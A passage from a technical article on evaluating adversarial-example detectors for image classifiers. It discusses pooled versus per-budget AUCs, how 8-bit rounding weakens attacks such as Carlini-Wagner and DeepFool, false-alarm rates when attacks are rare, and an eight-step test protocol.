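Pooling several strengths, as the object-detection study does, makes sense because it forces the detector to use one threshold for all of them, as a real system must. But the result depends on which strengths the researchers include. For the attack that invents objects in driving scenes, the seven separate AUCs average 85%. Leaving out the two lowest strengths raises the average to 95% for the same detector. The study's tests on pixel labelling start at a strength of 1, so readers can't compare the pooled figures for the two tasks.

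Fitting a new detector for each budget causes the opposite problem, because each result then assumes that the defender knew the budget in advance. The false positive rates derived from Lorenz and colleagues' results range from 2% to 43%, so no single threshold could have produced them. Metzen and colleagues found that a detector trained on large perturbations can do badly on small ones, which a test at only the training budget would miss.

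### Changes that disappear when the image is saved

Saving an attacked image as an 8-bit file rounds away any change of less than half a grey level. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) tested whether images from 20 public attack tools still fooled the classifier after rounding. Rounding lowered the success rate of 14 tools. The table gives the results for four of them on ImageNet photographs.

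| Attack | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 100% | 10% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 23% |
| L-BFGS, an early minimum-norm attack | 100% | 77% |
| BIM | 100% | 100% |

Rounding most weakens the attacks that researchers use to represent small perturbations. BIM takes steps of whole grey levels, so rounding does not change its images. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if it survived rounding. When rounding spoiled an example, they searched nearby whole-number values for one that worked. The public code that Bu and colleagues ran with its default settings presumably did not repair its images as well.

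Skipping the rounding step lets a detector learn to recognise fractional grey levels. It can also lead a study to count misses on attacks that no one could deliver as an ordinary image file. An L-infinity budget of 0.5/255 is too small to change any pixel by a whole grey level, so the top row of the CIFAR-10 table applies only to systems that accept unrounded pixel values.

Rounding is not a defence, though. Bu and colleagues also built an attack that searches only whole grey levels, and with perturbations of one grey level it succeeded almost every time.

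### When attacks are rare

Suppose one input in 10,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches 80% of attacks with a 5% false positive rate. In a million inputs, it catches 80 of the 100 attacks and raises 49,995 false alarms, so about 1 alarm in 600 is real. With a 0.5% false positive rate and the same detection rate, about 1 in 63 is real.

Catching more attacks barely raises the share of alarms that are real. Even with perfect detection, a 5% false positive rate would mean that only 1 alarm in 501 was real. For half the alarms to be real at 80% detection, the false positive rate would have to be 0.008%, far below any rate in the detection tests described so far. Someone also has to deal with the alarms, and people can't confirm a perturbation of one or two grey levels by looking at the picture.

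Measuring such low rates requires large tests. With 100 clean images, a detector whose true false positive rate is 0.5% would most likely raise no false alarms. With 10,000, it would raise about 50, enough to estimate the rate at roughly 0.4% to 0.6%.

The 20% of attacks that get through matter more if the attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent one-in-five chance of evading detection, the attacker needs five attempts on average to succeed.

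### A test protocol

1. Save every attacked image in the format that the real system receives, reload it, and only then run the classifier and the detector.
2. Test fixed budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels, and add a minimum-norm attack. Give the image size and the average L2 norm after rounding.
3. Report the classifier's accuracy at each budget with no detector. If some errors are much worse than others, such as a missed pedestrian, count them separately.
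4. Choose one threshold on clean images, for a false positive rate of 0.5% or less, and keep it for every attack and budget. Check the rate on at least 10,000 other clean images.
5. Give detection rates for successful and failed attacks separately at each budget, along with the share of all images on which the attack both succeeds and escapes. An AUC can supplement these figures but not replace them.
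6. Include budgets and attacks that the detector did not train on.
7. Add random noise of the same size, to find out whether the detector reacts to attacks or to any change.
8. Repeat the test with attacks that target the classifier and the detector together, at the small budgets as well as at 8/255.
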